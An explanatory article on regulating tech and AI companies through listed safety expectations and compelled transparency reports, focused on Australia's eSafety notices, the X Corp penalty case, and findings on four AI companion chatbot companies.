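# Listed safety duties and compelled transparency reports as a way to regulate AI developers

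## How listed safety duties and compelled reports work together

Some laws list the safety steps that a technology company should take, then rely mainly on a power to make the company report what it has done. Suppose a regulator sends a chatbot company written questions, such as how the chatbot responds to users who mention suicide, how the company checks users' ages, and how many staff review complaints. The regulator can fine the company for ignoring the questions. But if the company truthfully answers that it checks nobody's age and employs no reviewers, the regulator can publish and criticise that answer but cannot fine the company for weak safeguards.

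The steps behind those ten questions are *safety expectations*, which are safety outcomes or steps that a law lists and a company should meet, but can't be fined for neglecting. An *enforceable duty* is a safety obligation whose breach can itself bring a penalty. A company can also face a penalty for not answering the questions, but that is a duty to report, which the company can fully meet while its product stays dangerous. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which date from 2022, are the clearest example. Compliance with them was "not mandatory", according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), but a company that failed to answer the Commissioner's reporting notices risked a civil penalty.

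One legal system can use both listed duties and compelled reports. Australia's online safety codes and standards are enforceable, and they cover a narrower range of material than the expectations do. This makes sense because a legislature can more comfortably write a broad list in loose terms such as "reasonable steps" when breaching an item doesn't carry a fine.

### Three kinds of compelled report

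A *compelled report* is any account of a company's safety measures that the law requires the company to give to a regulator or the public. There are three kinds, which differ mainly in what triggers them.

The chatbot company's ten answers respond to a *transparency notice*, a regulator's binding demand that a named company answer set questions about its safety measures. Notices let a regulator focus on areas where it suspects problems and compare several competitors' answers to the same questions. But the regulator must already know enough to ask good questions, and a company that receives no notice reports nothing.

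A *standing disclosure* is one that the law requires from every covered company, without the regulator having to demand it. For developers of advanced AI models, the typical example is a published *safety framework*, in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Disclosure doesn't depend on which companies the regulator chooses to target, but the legislature has to settle the topics in advance, and the company often decides how much detail to give on each one.

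An *incident report* is due within a set time after a defined safety event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, sets out four choices in designing a reporting system: which events count, what information the report must contain, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to ask about. They tend to arrive after something has gone wrong, although a law can define "incident" broadly enough to include near misses. Some systems keep reports confidential to encourage people to file them. For example, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator.

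Any of these reports can be public or confidential. Bommasani and colleagues favoured public disclosure in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources to look for it. They accepted that companies could give some material, such as details of an unrepaired security flaw or sensitive commercial information, only to the government, if the government can keep it secure. A regulator can also collect the full answers and publish a summary. The eSafety Commissioner did this, and asked companies to identify anything that should stay unpublished and to give reasons.

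### Five questions for describing a law

Laws of this type look similar at first, and their names ("transparency act", "duty of care") are a poor guide to how strong they are. Five questions help distinguish them.

| Question | Answer in the chatbot example | Answers that other laws might give |
|---|---|---|
| What are the duties? | Safety expectations about self-harm, age checks and complaints | Enforceable duties; an obligation to write and follow a safety framework |
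| What triggers a report? | A transparency notice | A fixed date, the release of a new model, or an incident |
| Who receives it? | The regulator, which may publish it | The public, a different agency, or both |
| Who checks it? | The regulator's own staff | An outside auditor, or nobody |
| What is penalised? | Failure to answer | A false answer, a late incident report, a broken promise in a safety framework, or weak safeguards |

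How a law handles checking and penalties usually matters most. Two laws with identical duties will affect companies very differently if one funds inspectors and the other leaves the regulator to file reports unread. When the regulator lacks staff or technical skill, one way to check companies is an *independent audit*, in which an outside body examines whether a company's conduct matches its duties and its reports.

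### Why a legislature chooses this design

AI companies know far more about their own products than any regulator does. Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. With so little disclosed, a legislature may not know which safeguards to require. Compelled reports give it information for choosing them, and can help it decide later whether stricter law is necessary.

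Technical rules are also hard to write well and soon go out of date. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argued that a fixed rule requires the regulator to know the right action or outcome in advance, and that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for that. One of their examples is a ban on developers using racial data. Under such a ban, a model can still learn to discriminate from data that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and the developer may be unable to find and correct the problem. They acknowledged that their argument has limits. A precise rule may work where a risk is well specified. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The difficulty of writing technical rules therefore does not by itself justify leaving every safety step unenforceable.

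The remaining reason is publicity. Australia's government expected its scheme to improve conduct by "imposing reputational costs for non-compliance", in the words of an explanatory memorandum quoted by the eSafety Commissioner. Bommasani and colleagues argued similarly that if companies must disclose their safety measures and somebody verifies them, a company that falls behind its competitors will attract scrutiny. But they conceded that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure, and reported that some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. Publicity can only work if somebody reads the reports, understands them, and can make the company lose customers, investment or political goodwill.

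### Management-based regulation

Rules on food and pollution used a similar design earlier. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three points at which a regulator can intervene in a firm's work. A technology-based rule governs what the firm does, such as requiring a particular machine. A performance-based rule governs the result, such as limiting the bacteria in meat. *Management-based regulation* applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to identify its own hazards, choose its own controls and, in most versions, keep records and correct failures. US food safety rules took this form in the 1990s. A meat plant has to find the points in its process where contamination can occur, set a limit for each, and monitor them.

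Whether a disclosure rule counts as management-based regulation depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer treated disclosure meant to inform the public as a goal in its own right, which a regulator can pursue by various means. They counted a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it aims to make managers notice and change what their firm does. Most laws on AI safety reports seem to have both aims.

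Management-based regulation is most useful, on their account, where two difficulties coincide: the government cannot cheaply measure the outcome it cares about, and firms differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single technical rule suits them all. AI development has both features. Whether the approach then succeeds depends on incentives, and Coglianese and Lazer set these out in a small model. It has four quantities:

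- *C*, the cost to the firm of making a plan;
- *M*, the firm's net gain or loss from carrying the plan out, which it learns only after planning;
- *P₁*, the expected penalty for failing to plan;
- *P₂*, the expected penalty for planning and then failing to follow through.

The expected penalty rises with the size of the sanction and the chance that the regulator detects the failure. A firm with a finished plan will carry it out if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that following through costs less than the penalty for not doing so. When *P₂* is zero, the firm acts only if *M* is positive, meaning that the safeguard benefits the firm even without a penalty.

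The chatbot example corresponds roughly to a positive *P₁* and a *P₂* of zero. The company must examine and describe its safeguards, but nobody can fine it for leaving them unchanged. This can work when a company would not otherwise have looked for improvements, because it expected *M* to be smaller than *C*, but finds some worth making once it looks. A Massachusetts law of this kind required firms to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but the results are self-reported, and "at least some" may cover very small projects. Many other New England states also saw better-than-average falls in toxic emissions without a comparable law.

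The harder case is a safeguard that protects the public but loses the company money, such as an age check that drives away users. Here *M* is negative, so under the model a reporting obligation alone will change nothing. Coglianese and Lazer thought that firms most often lacked sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through. Bad publicity might act as an informal *P₂* if it hurts firms enough. We can't learn from the Massachusetts survey whether it does, because the state kept firms' plans from the public.

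Where firms lack the incentive to plan well or follow through, the success of management-based regulation depends mainly on the state's ability to detect and penalise these failures. The main weakness is that firms may comply superficially or conceal what they find. This kind of regulation relies on the firm's expertise to uncover hazards that an inspector would miss, and the firm can most easily leave those same hazards out of its report.

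The early record of the US food rules shows how much such rules depend on inspection. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, usually to examine a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so inspectors reviewed paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Meat and poultry plants all had inspectors present, but in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Even so, Salmonella in sampled meat fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer cautioned that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. The results suggest that imperfect compliance may still do some good. They also suggest that a regulator who reads a chatbot company's answers without testing the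 chatbot has much the same problem as an inspector who reviews paperwork while the production line is idle.

Two common remedies have drawbacks. A *limited-use protection* restricts how the government may use reported information to penalise the company that reported it. This encourages candour but gives up evidence that could have supported penalties. Independent audits add expertise, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Crum still concluded that AI regulation of this type will need some form of auditing, because without continuing oversight firms may produce the required analyses and plans only as a formality.

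### Two kinds of risk, and the meaning of "frontier"

Lawmakers have used this design against two very different kinds of harm. A *content-based risk* is a risk of harm from what a service shows, says or generates, such as a companion chatbot sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old. Such harm recurs, victims and parents complain about it, and a regulator can often test for it by opening an account. A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of a rare event with mass casualties or very large damage, such as a small group making and releasing a deadly virus with help it needed from an AI model. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as catastrophic. Regulators have few or no past cases to check a company's account of catastrophic risk against, so it is less clear that compelled reports work as well for these risks as they do for content-based ones.

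Rules on content also usually apply to whoever runs the service that people use, while rules on catastrophic risk usually apply to whoever builds the underlying model. These can be different companies, since a company that runs a companion chatbot may rent access to a model that somebody else trained. Bommasani and colleagues described *foundation models* as general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. *Frontier models* are the most capable of these.

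Legislatures usually define the most capable models by a number, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. The common measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total, so only a company with access to a very large data centre can train a model on that scale. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models of this class, and some laws add a revenue test so that the heaviest obligations fall on large firms.

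Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may come to miss models it was meant to cover. Bommasani and colleagues accepted thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to provide a way to change the number and, if needed, what it measures.

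## Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, 2022 to 2026

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2021, and the government issued its list of safety expectations in January 2022. The expectations applied to social networks, messaging apps, games and some AI services, and dealt mainly with content-based risks such as child sexual abuse material. The scheme had no compute threshold because it regulated online services rather than AI models. By 2026 the eSafety Commissioner had spent four years questioning companies about the expectations. That record is evidence of whether large companies answer a regulator's questions and whether they improve anything afterwards.

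This section describes the rules in force from 11 December 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021) still listed them as the latest version in July 2026. Australia's Digital Duty of Care law of 2026 replaces the expectations after a transition period, which the draft bill set at 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026).

### What the expectations covered

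The original text of the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) left the list to the communications minister, who could issue it in a legal instrument called a determination. The minister first had to publish a draft and allow at least 30 days for comment. A determination could cover three kinds of service: "social media services"; "relevant electronic services", which included email, messaging, dating and online games; and "designated internet services", which included websites, file storage and some services that offer generative AI.

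Parliament did not give the minister a free hand. Every determination had to contain a set of *core expectations*, under which a company would:

- take reasonable steps to make its service safe to use, and consult the Commissioner on what those steps are;
- take reasonable steps to minimise certain material, including cyberbullying of children, intimate images posted without consent, child sexual abuse material and material that advocates terrorism;
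- take reasonable steps to keep children away from adult material such as pornography;
- give users clear ways to report harmful material and breaches of the service's own terms;
- answer certain requests for information from the Commissioner within 30 days.

The minister could add to the core expectations. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Determination 2022* (2022) marks which sections are core. Under the additions, companies running encrypted services should develop ways to detect unlawful or harmful material, and companies allowing anonymous accounts should take steps to prevent their misuse. The determination gave examples of reasonable steps but prescribed none. Each company had to be able to justify its choices, and what was reasonable varied with the harm involved and the company's resources.

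In May 2024 the minister added expectations on recommender systems, the best interests of children, and generative AI. Under the new section 8A, companies were expected to take reasonable steps to make their generative AI features safe. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024) gives examples of such steps, such as assessing and reducing safety risks at every stage from design to after release, and giving users tools that explain generative AI. The first example is close to what a safety framework contains. The older expectations already applied to harmful material however it was made, so a social network should have dealt with AI-generated abuse images even before the amendment. Section 8A focused on the AI feature that produces such images.

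The eSafety Commissioner was restating the Act when she called compliance "not mandatory". Under the Act, a determination "does not impose a duty that is enforceable by proceedings in a court". In the spring of 2026, officials at her office, eSafety, prepared for questions from senators about why they had not acted against companies that fell short. Their suggested answer, in eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), was that the expectations "are about transparency rather than enforcement".

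### How a transparency notice worked

The Commissioner began by choosing a company. The Act required her to consider how many complaints she had received about the service in the past year, any weaknesses in the company's safety practices or terms of use, and whether it had previously broken the reporting rules. She could also consider other matters, such as how many children used the service. Although the scheme covered most of the consumer internet, eSafety generally thought four recipients was the right number for one-off notices, because a larger group would delay its review of the answers.

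A *non-periodic notice* required one report about a past period of six to 24 months. A *periodic notice* required repeated reports, at intervals of six to 24 months, so that eSafety could follow a company over time. The Commissioner could also require reports from a whole class of services at once, which would have come close to a standing disclosure requirement, but eSafety's counts of its activity list no use of this power.

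eSafety sent the questions with a template for the answers. Some questions required a yes or no, some a description, and others figures such as the number of staff or the results of a safety tool. If a question asked for all of a company's detection tools, the company had to list every one rather than give a few examples. It had to answer truthfully and "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so", and it could not withhold trade secrets. If it did not collect a figure, it could offer other data, but only after checking with eSafety.

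Companies had at least 28 days to report, counted from the notice for a one-off report and from the end of the interval covered for a periodic one. A company that objected to a notice could seek an internal review or go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. X Corp., which owns the social network X, challenged a notice about how its chatbot Grok guarded against material supporting terrorism, and the Tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

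After considering requests for confidentiality, eSafety published summaries of the answers. Its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* explains that eSafety wanted researchers, journalists and the public to use the summaries to pressure companies.

If a company answered late, incompletely or not at all, eSafety could issue a formal warning or publish a statement that the company had not complied with the notice. It could also issue an *infringement notice*, which demands a fixed sum without a court hearing. If the company didn't pay, eSafety could ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty. eSafety could also seek an injunction or accept a court-enforceable promise from the company.

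The Commissioner could separately publish a statement that a company had failed to meet an expectation. This was the scheme's only direct sanction for weak safeguards, and it relied entirely on damage to the company's reputation. Before publishing a statement, eSafety gave the company a chance to argue against it.

A candid answer could still get a company into trouble under other rules. The Act did not let anyone refuse to report because the answer might be incriminating. It kept individuals' reports out of most later penalty and criminal cases against them, but gave companies no such protection. eSafety could use a company's report when judging whether it had complied with the enforceable online safety codes and standards, so a company that admitted it did little to detect abuse material might help eSafety build a case under a standard. This made the notices more useful to eSafety and gave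 companies a reason to be guarded.

### The notices to Twitter and Telegram

In February 2023 eSafety questioned several large technology companies, including Twitter, about child sexual abuse on their services. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous year. Justice Wheelahan's 2026 judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* describes what happened next.

Twitter, Inc. received the notice on 22 February and had 35 days to answer 31 questions about the period from January 2022 to January 2023. Most required a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation. On 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist as a separate company. X Corp. sent a report on the due date, 29 March, but left five parts of questions unanswered, although it could have answered them, and only partly answered another 25. The gaps affected 14 of the 31 questions.

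On 6 April eSafety wrote to X Corp. listing the deficiencies, and on 5 May the company sent a supplementary response. Both sides later agreed that the breach had ended that day. The regulator therefore got its missing answers about a month after sending an ordinary letter, before it had fined anyone.

Later in 2023 eSafety issued X Corp. an infringement notice for A$610,500 because it had not answered some of eSafety's questions properly. Google had also failed to answer some questions properly but received only a formal warning, because eSafety regarded X Corp.'s failure as more serious, according to Information Age. X Corp. did not pay, and in December eSafety asked the Federal Court for a civil penalty.

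X Corp. also argued that it had no obligation to respond because eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed. Wheelahan rejected the argument in October 2024, finding that X Corp. had "failed on all its claims" (Fortune, 2024). Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, who once worked for Twitter, said that a win for X might have let foreign companies escape Australian regulation by merging. The Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025.

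X Corp. then settled. On 21 May 2026 it admitted the breach, and Wheelahan ordered it to pay a A$650,000 penalty and A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Both sides had proposed these amounts, but the judge had to decide whether they were appropriate. The agreed maximum penalty was A$687,500. He noted in the company's favour that the breach was short, that this was Twitter's first such notice, and that the answers took considerable time and resources to prepare. But he thought a company of X's size should pay close to the maximum, so that the penalty would be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business".

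The case ended more than three years after the answers were due, and X's penalty and costs contribution together came to only A$139,500 more than the infringement notice it had refused to pay. That excludes X's own legal fees, but these were probably small for a company that Musk bought for US$44 billion. The case was more valuable as a precedent than as a financial penalty. A company can no longer avoid an Australian notice merely by merging, and Wheelahan described the reporting requirements as "an essential aspect of enforcing those expectations".

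A company had to answer only as far as it was capable of doing so, and Wheelahan observed that the two sides could have argued at length about what X was capable of. Because X settled and admitted the breach, the court also did not have to decide how far a company must search its records, or what happens when it has stored its data in a way that makes answering difficult.

The court also limited what became public. Wheelahan kept X's full responses confidential because they described how the company detected abuse material, and offenders might have used the details to avoid detection. Outsiders had to rely on eSafety's summary.

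Telegram, the messaging company, was slower than X. It responded to its notice 160 days late, and eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$957,780. Telegram did not pay and went to the Federal Court, where it also disputed which company was responsible, arguing that the one named on the notice, Telegram FZ LLC, did not provide the Telegram service. It later dropped the case. By April 2026 eSafety had taken action over only four notices, sent to X Corp., Google and Telegram. One of these actions, in January 2024, was a public statement that X had given inaccurate and incomplete answers about online hate.

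### Why accounts of the maximum penalty differ

The Act sets the maximum penalty for failing to comply with a notice at 500 penalty units, which a court can multiply by five for a company. A *penalty unit* is a sum that many Australian laws use to set fines, and its value rises over time. The agreed maximum for X's breach in 2023 was A$687,500, which implies a unit of A$275 at 2,500 units. eSafety's briefing of April 2026 gives a maximum of A$825,000, which implies a unit of A$330. Press and law-firm accounts have variously put the maximum at about A$800,000, about A$800,000 for every day of delay, and A$49.5 million.

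When eSafety fined X in 2023, Bird & Bird's *Big tech falls short on child protection claims* reported that X also faced possible fines of A$780,000 a day. That figure is probably based on section 93(2) of the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, a general rule that treats each day past a missed deadline as a separate breach. eSafety seems to have counted more than one breach against Telegram, since the fine in its infringement notice exceeded the maximum for a single breach.

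The two sides agreed to use the maximum penalty for one breach, without multiplying it by the number of days, and the judge accepted this. X's breach lasted 38 days, so the maximum at the full daily rate would have been about A$26 million. Because this was a settlement, it does not rule out daily penalties in a contested case, but it also does not establish a penalty of A$825,000 a day for ignoring a notice.

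The A$49.5 million penalty applies to duties other than reporting. In December 2024 Parliament required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) set the penalty for breaching that duty at 30,000 penalty units, or A$49.5 million for a company at the 2026 unit value. It set the same penalty for breaching an industry standard or ignoring a direction to comply with an industry code. Breaching a standard had previously carried 500 units, the same as ignoring a reporting notice. Parliament did not change the reporting penalty, so by 2026 a company risked a penalty 60 times as large for breaching a standard as for ignoring a reporting notice.

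Because of this gap, a company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay A$825,000 for withholding answers rather than give eSafety evidence for an A$49.5 million case. No known case clearly shows a company withholding answers for this reason, and X did eventually provide its answers.

### What eSafety collected

By mid-April 2026 eSafety had given companies 27 non-periodic notices and eight periodic notices, made 11 information requests and published eight reports, according to its briefing. Its website, updated a week later, listed only seven information requests. eSafety sent seven requests about age checks in late 2024 and had since asked game companies for their user numbers, so the website may have omitted the recent requests. These requests rely on the core expectation that companies will provide information within 30 days. Ignoring a request carries no fine but can lead to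 a critical public statement.

The topics of the notices followed eSafety's priorities. After the early notices on child abuse and online hate, eSafety questioned four AI companion chatbot companies, and in April 2026 it asked the companies behind Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam about grooming, extremism and bullying. One-off notices like these can reveal that a company lacks a safeguard, but not whether it later adds one.

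The periodic notices were better suited to measuring change. In July 2024 eSafety gave them to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. Each had to report every six months for two years on how it dealt with child sexual abuse and with sexual extortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. eSafety planned four public reports and had published three by July 2026, the third of which no longer covered Skype.

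### Whether companies changed their conduct

The first report came out in August 2025. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts* described "minimal progress" since its one-off reports of 2022 and 2023, even though those had already identified failures. Google and Apple did not say how many staff worked on trust and safety. The April 2026 briefing lists no enforcement action over this omission, which suggests that eSafety did not pursue every omission as it had pursued X's.

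Later reports described more specific improvements. Several involved *hash matching*, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. The table combines changes for the first half of 2025, from eSafety's briefing, with changes for the second half, from *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech response*, a Reuters report in Dawn.

| Company | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
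|---|---|---|
| Apple | Continued developing its warnings about sensitive images | No improvement named; gaps in reporting tools on iMessage |
| Discord | Began hash matching for known abuse videos | Blocked links to abuse material; gaps in reporting tools |
| Google | Joined Take It Down, a service that helps remove sexual images of children | Took steps to detect known abuse material; gaps in reporting tools on Google Messages |
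| Meta, including WhatsApp | Used more sources for its list of phrases that suggest sexual extortion | Used new tools to detect grooming; gaps in reporting tools on WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | Expanded hash matching in Outlook attachments and OneDrive | Detected live abuse in video calls |
| Snap | No improvement named | Took steps to detect known abuse material |

eSafety regarded such changes as evidence that its powers worked. Its officials planned to tell senators that they had seen improvements in safety through the action they had taken, and that the latest report supported this. The changes are specific and concern real products, so they are better evidence than a company's general promise to do more. Discord and Microsoft reported something new in both periods.

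The dates make it harder to attribute the changes to publicity. eSafety published its first periodic report in August 2025, after the changes in the table's first column, and its second in February 2026, after the period covered by the second column. For example, the criticism of weak detection in video calls in the February report cannot have caused a change that Microsoft had made by December 2025. The first report might have influenced the later changes, and the reports of 2022 and 2023 might have influenced all of them.

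The questions may have mattered more, because a company that knows it must answer the same question in six months has a reason to start work before anyone publishes its answer. eSafety said it designed the repeated notices to keep up the pressure.

But the same companies were under other pressures. Australia's enforceable standard for messaging services came into use around the middle of 2025, and large technology companies also answer to regulators, courts and customers in other countries. eSafety did not compare companies that received notices with similar companies that didn't. The table shows that several companies improved while under notice, but not how much the notices contributed.

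Across the second and third reports, eSafety continued to find weak detection of livestreamed abuse and inadequate action against sexual extortion. Its investigators found blackmailers repeatedly using the same scripts. Language analysis software could have recognised these scripts, but companies were not making full use of it. Inman Grant said eSafety had given companies evidence and clear guidance: "Even when we've laid this out, we haven't seen adequate responses".

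Some of these gaps may involve costly safeguards, which a reporting duty alone will not produce in Coglianese and Lazer's model. Scanning live calls or private messages may be expensive, but privacy concerns could also explain some of these gaps. eSafety accepted that a tool suitable for one service might be disproportionate on another.

The strongest objection to the scheme is that companies reported on their own performance. Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety boss seeks easier access to documents* reports that in August 2026 Inman Grant told a Senate committee that relying on platforms' own figures was "like relying on the accused to write their own confession". She was discussing the age limit for social media, and wanted more power to obtain companies' documents and data. Her complaint applies at least as strongly to the expectations, because eSafety also relied on written answers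 to enforce them and the companies faced smaller penalties.

The analogy goes a little too far. Companies under notice did admit embarrassing things, including that they lacked tools their competitors used. A company can't easily evade a yes-or-no question about whether its service scans for known abuse videos, and a false answer is risky if employees or outside researchers know the truth. eSafety also checked answers against its own investigations and evidence from academics and charities. It said that X had given inaccurate answers on online hate.

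Self-reporting is much weaker evidence of whether a safeguard works. A company can truthfully say that it has a tool for detecting grooming even if the tool misses most cases, and the company may not have measured how many it misses. Inman Grant returned to this problem in a November 2026 statement marking ten years as Commissioner. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued that company policies and assurances could not show whether safeguards worked, and that regulators needed the skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems for themselves.

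## Australia's reporting notices to four AI companion companies

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that a company markets as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent one-off transparency notices to the companies behind four of them: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to report how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025. All four answered, and eSafety published a summary in March 2026.

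The four companies were much smaller than those eSafety had questioned before. Nomi had seven staff. Character.AI, the largest, had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025, according to eSafety. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 8% had used an AI companion at some point, equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. Five per cent had used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and fewer than 1% had used each of the other two. eSafety said its reason for choosing the four was not that it thought them worse than their competitors.

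### What eSafety asked

The questions covered most of the points at which a company can make a chatbot safer. eSafety asked how each company checked users' ages and what it did about users it found were too young. It asked whether the company searched its training data for harmful material, and whether it did any *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful responses. It asked whether the company screened *prompts* (what users type) and *outputs* (what the model produces), how it responded to talk of suicide or self-harm, and how many people worked on safety. The harmful material was child sexual abuse material, self-harm material and pornography, including sexually explicit chats with children.

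The companies had to say which of their models each safeguard covered. This mattered because all four ran several models, many of them built by others. Chub AI relied entirely on models that members of open-source communities had modified and shared, and about two-thirds of Nomi's were unmodified commercial models. eSafety sent no notices to the outside developers. It accepted that a company may not know what data went into someone else's model, but still held the company responsible for screening prompts and outputs.

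### What the companies answered

None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on the age users gave at sign-up, app store ratings, or both. Apple's ratings only stopped children whose parents had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found a user below its minimum age, while the other three suspended or banned such users. Character.AI ran a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters and fewer characters, but a child could avoid it by claiming to be an adult.

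The table gives the companies' other main answers, as reported by eSafety. "New" abuse material is material that no one has yet confirmed and added to a database of known files, so hash matching cannot find it.

| Company | Safety staff | When a user mentioned self-harm | Screening of prompts | Screening of outputs | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37, including 16 moderators | Directed the user to support | All models | All relevant models | All models in use |
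| Chai | 6.5, including part-time engineers | No referral to support, according to eSafety | None on 22% of models | None on 11% of models | All models in use |
| Chub AI | None | No referral; did not look for such prompts | Blocked keywords for new abuse material on 56% of models; nothing for self-harm or pornography | None | Some models |
| Nomi | None dedicated to safety | No referral to support | None for new abuse material on 33% of models, or for self-harm and pornography on 50% | None for new abuse material on 50% of models; figures for other material conflict | Some models |

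eSafety's report contradicts itself on Nomi's answers about output checks. The main text puts the share of Nomi's models without these checks at 17% for self-harm and 33% for pornography, but the description of the accompanying chart gives 83% and 67%. One pair of figures may actually be the share of models with checks, but the report does not show which version is right.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often children were exposed to harm, because one model may handle most of a service's conversations while another only makes pictures. Nomi's figures are all close to multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that it ran about six models, so 17% probably means a single model. Nomi's proprietary model was among those with no screening of prompts for self-harm or pornography, which probably matters more than the overall share.

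Counts of complaints are hard to compare too. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography, 1,527 of child abuse material and 642 of self-harm material during the three months. Nomi confirmed no reports of pornography, two of child abuse material and two of self-harm material. Character.AI had more users and many more people to review reports, so its higher numbers don't show that it was more dangerous. eSafety also counted only reports of material that broke a company's own terms. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it had no pornography breaches to count.

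It is also unclear how Chai responded to self-harm. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support, but Chai said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched the user to a different model, which offered "resources and de-escalation". Chai also said it was still rolling out a system for redirecting such messages, so the two accounts may describe different times. Character.AI checked every user's prompts against a list of terms. In its under-18 version, it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies to decide when to refer a child to support. For a child who had signed up as an adult, Character.AI used only the list, so the child might have received no referral after describing despair in terms that were not on it.

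Some answers pointed to possible breaches of rules that were already enforceable. According to eSafety, Australia's standards on unlawful material require AI companion companies to report child abuse material. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported any to the police or to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports. Character.AI reported known material that it found in prompts, but not new material. Larger companies had also given damaging answers when eSafety questioned them directly.

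### What eSafety could not verify

eSafety ran no technical tests and did no independent research to check the answers. It also declined to comment on how well the companies' tools worked. Character.AI's claim to screen every model therefore gives no idea of how many harmful messages got through.

eSafety asked the companies for the error rate of each tool, but they often didn't know it or measured performance in other ways. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had once recorded them for some tools but had stopped. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said it used other measures, such as testing how common harmful material was. A regulator can't solve this by demanding more honest answers, because a company can't report what it hasn't measured.

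eSafety's survey provides some evidence from users, but it doesn't test any one company's account. Among children who had used an AI companion or a general AI assistant, 4% said it had shared a nude image or video with them, and 3% said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them. The published results do not separate companions from assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more children use.

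Outsiders can run basic checks on a chatbot. Shortly before the report came out, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products, partly by asking them for restricted material and checking their responses. iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* carried the results. Outsiders can't inspect training data or count moderators this way, so such a review would not have replaced the notices. But eSafety could have used both to test whether each chatbot behaved as its owner claimed.

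### What the companies changed

eSafety presented several changes as having followed the notices. The dates support this for some of them:

- **Before the notice:** Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, and it withdrew from the country on 1 October.
- **After the notice:** In early 2026 Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat for those under 18. Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia.
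- **Promised or in progress:** Nomi committed to further age checks. Character.AI was developing a tool to detect distress in a user's messages.
- **Timing unclear:** Nomi added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. It did this after 30 September, but possibly before the notice arrived. Chai also listed better tools for user reports and a system for redirecting harmful prompts, which it may have begun earlier.

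eSafety's press release counted Chub AI's withdrawal among the developments since October's notices, although its own report dates the withdrawal to 15 days before them. Informal contact with eSafety might have prompted the decision, but the notice itself cannot have done so. Nor did withdrawal make the product safer for children elsewhere. Before leaving, Chub AI had shown Australians who searched for some companions a message that their law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN", meaning software that can hide a user's location.

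Chai's subscription requirement makes casual use by children less likely, but a teenager with a payment card can still subscribe. Character.AI did the most, and Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reported that Inman Grant publicly credited it with "taking important steps".

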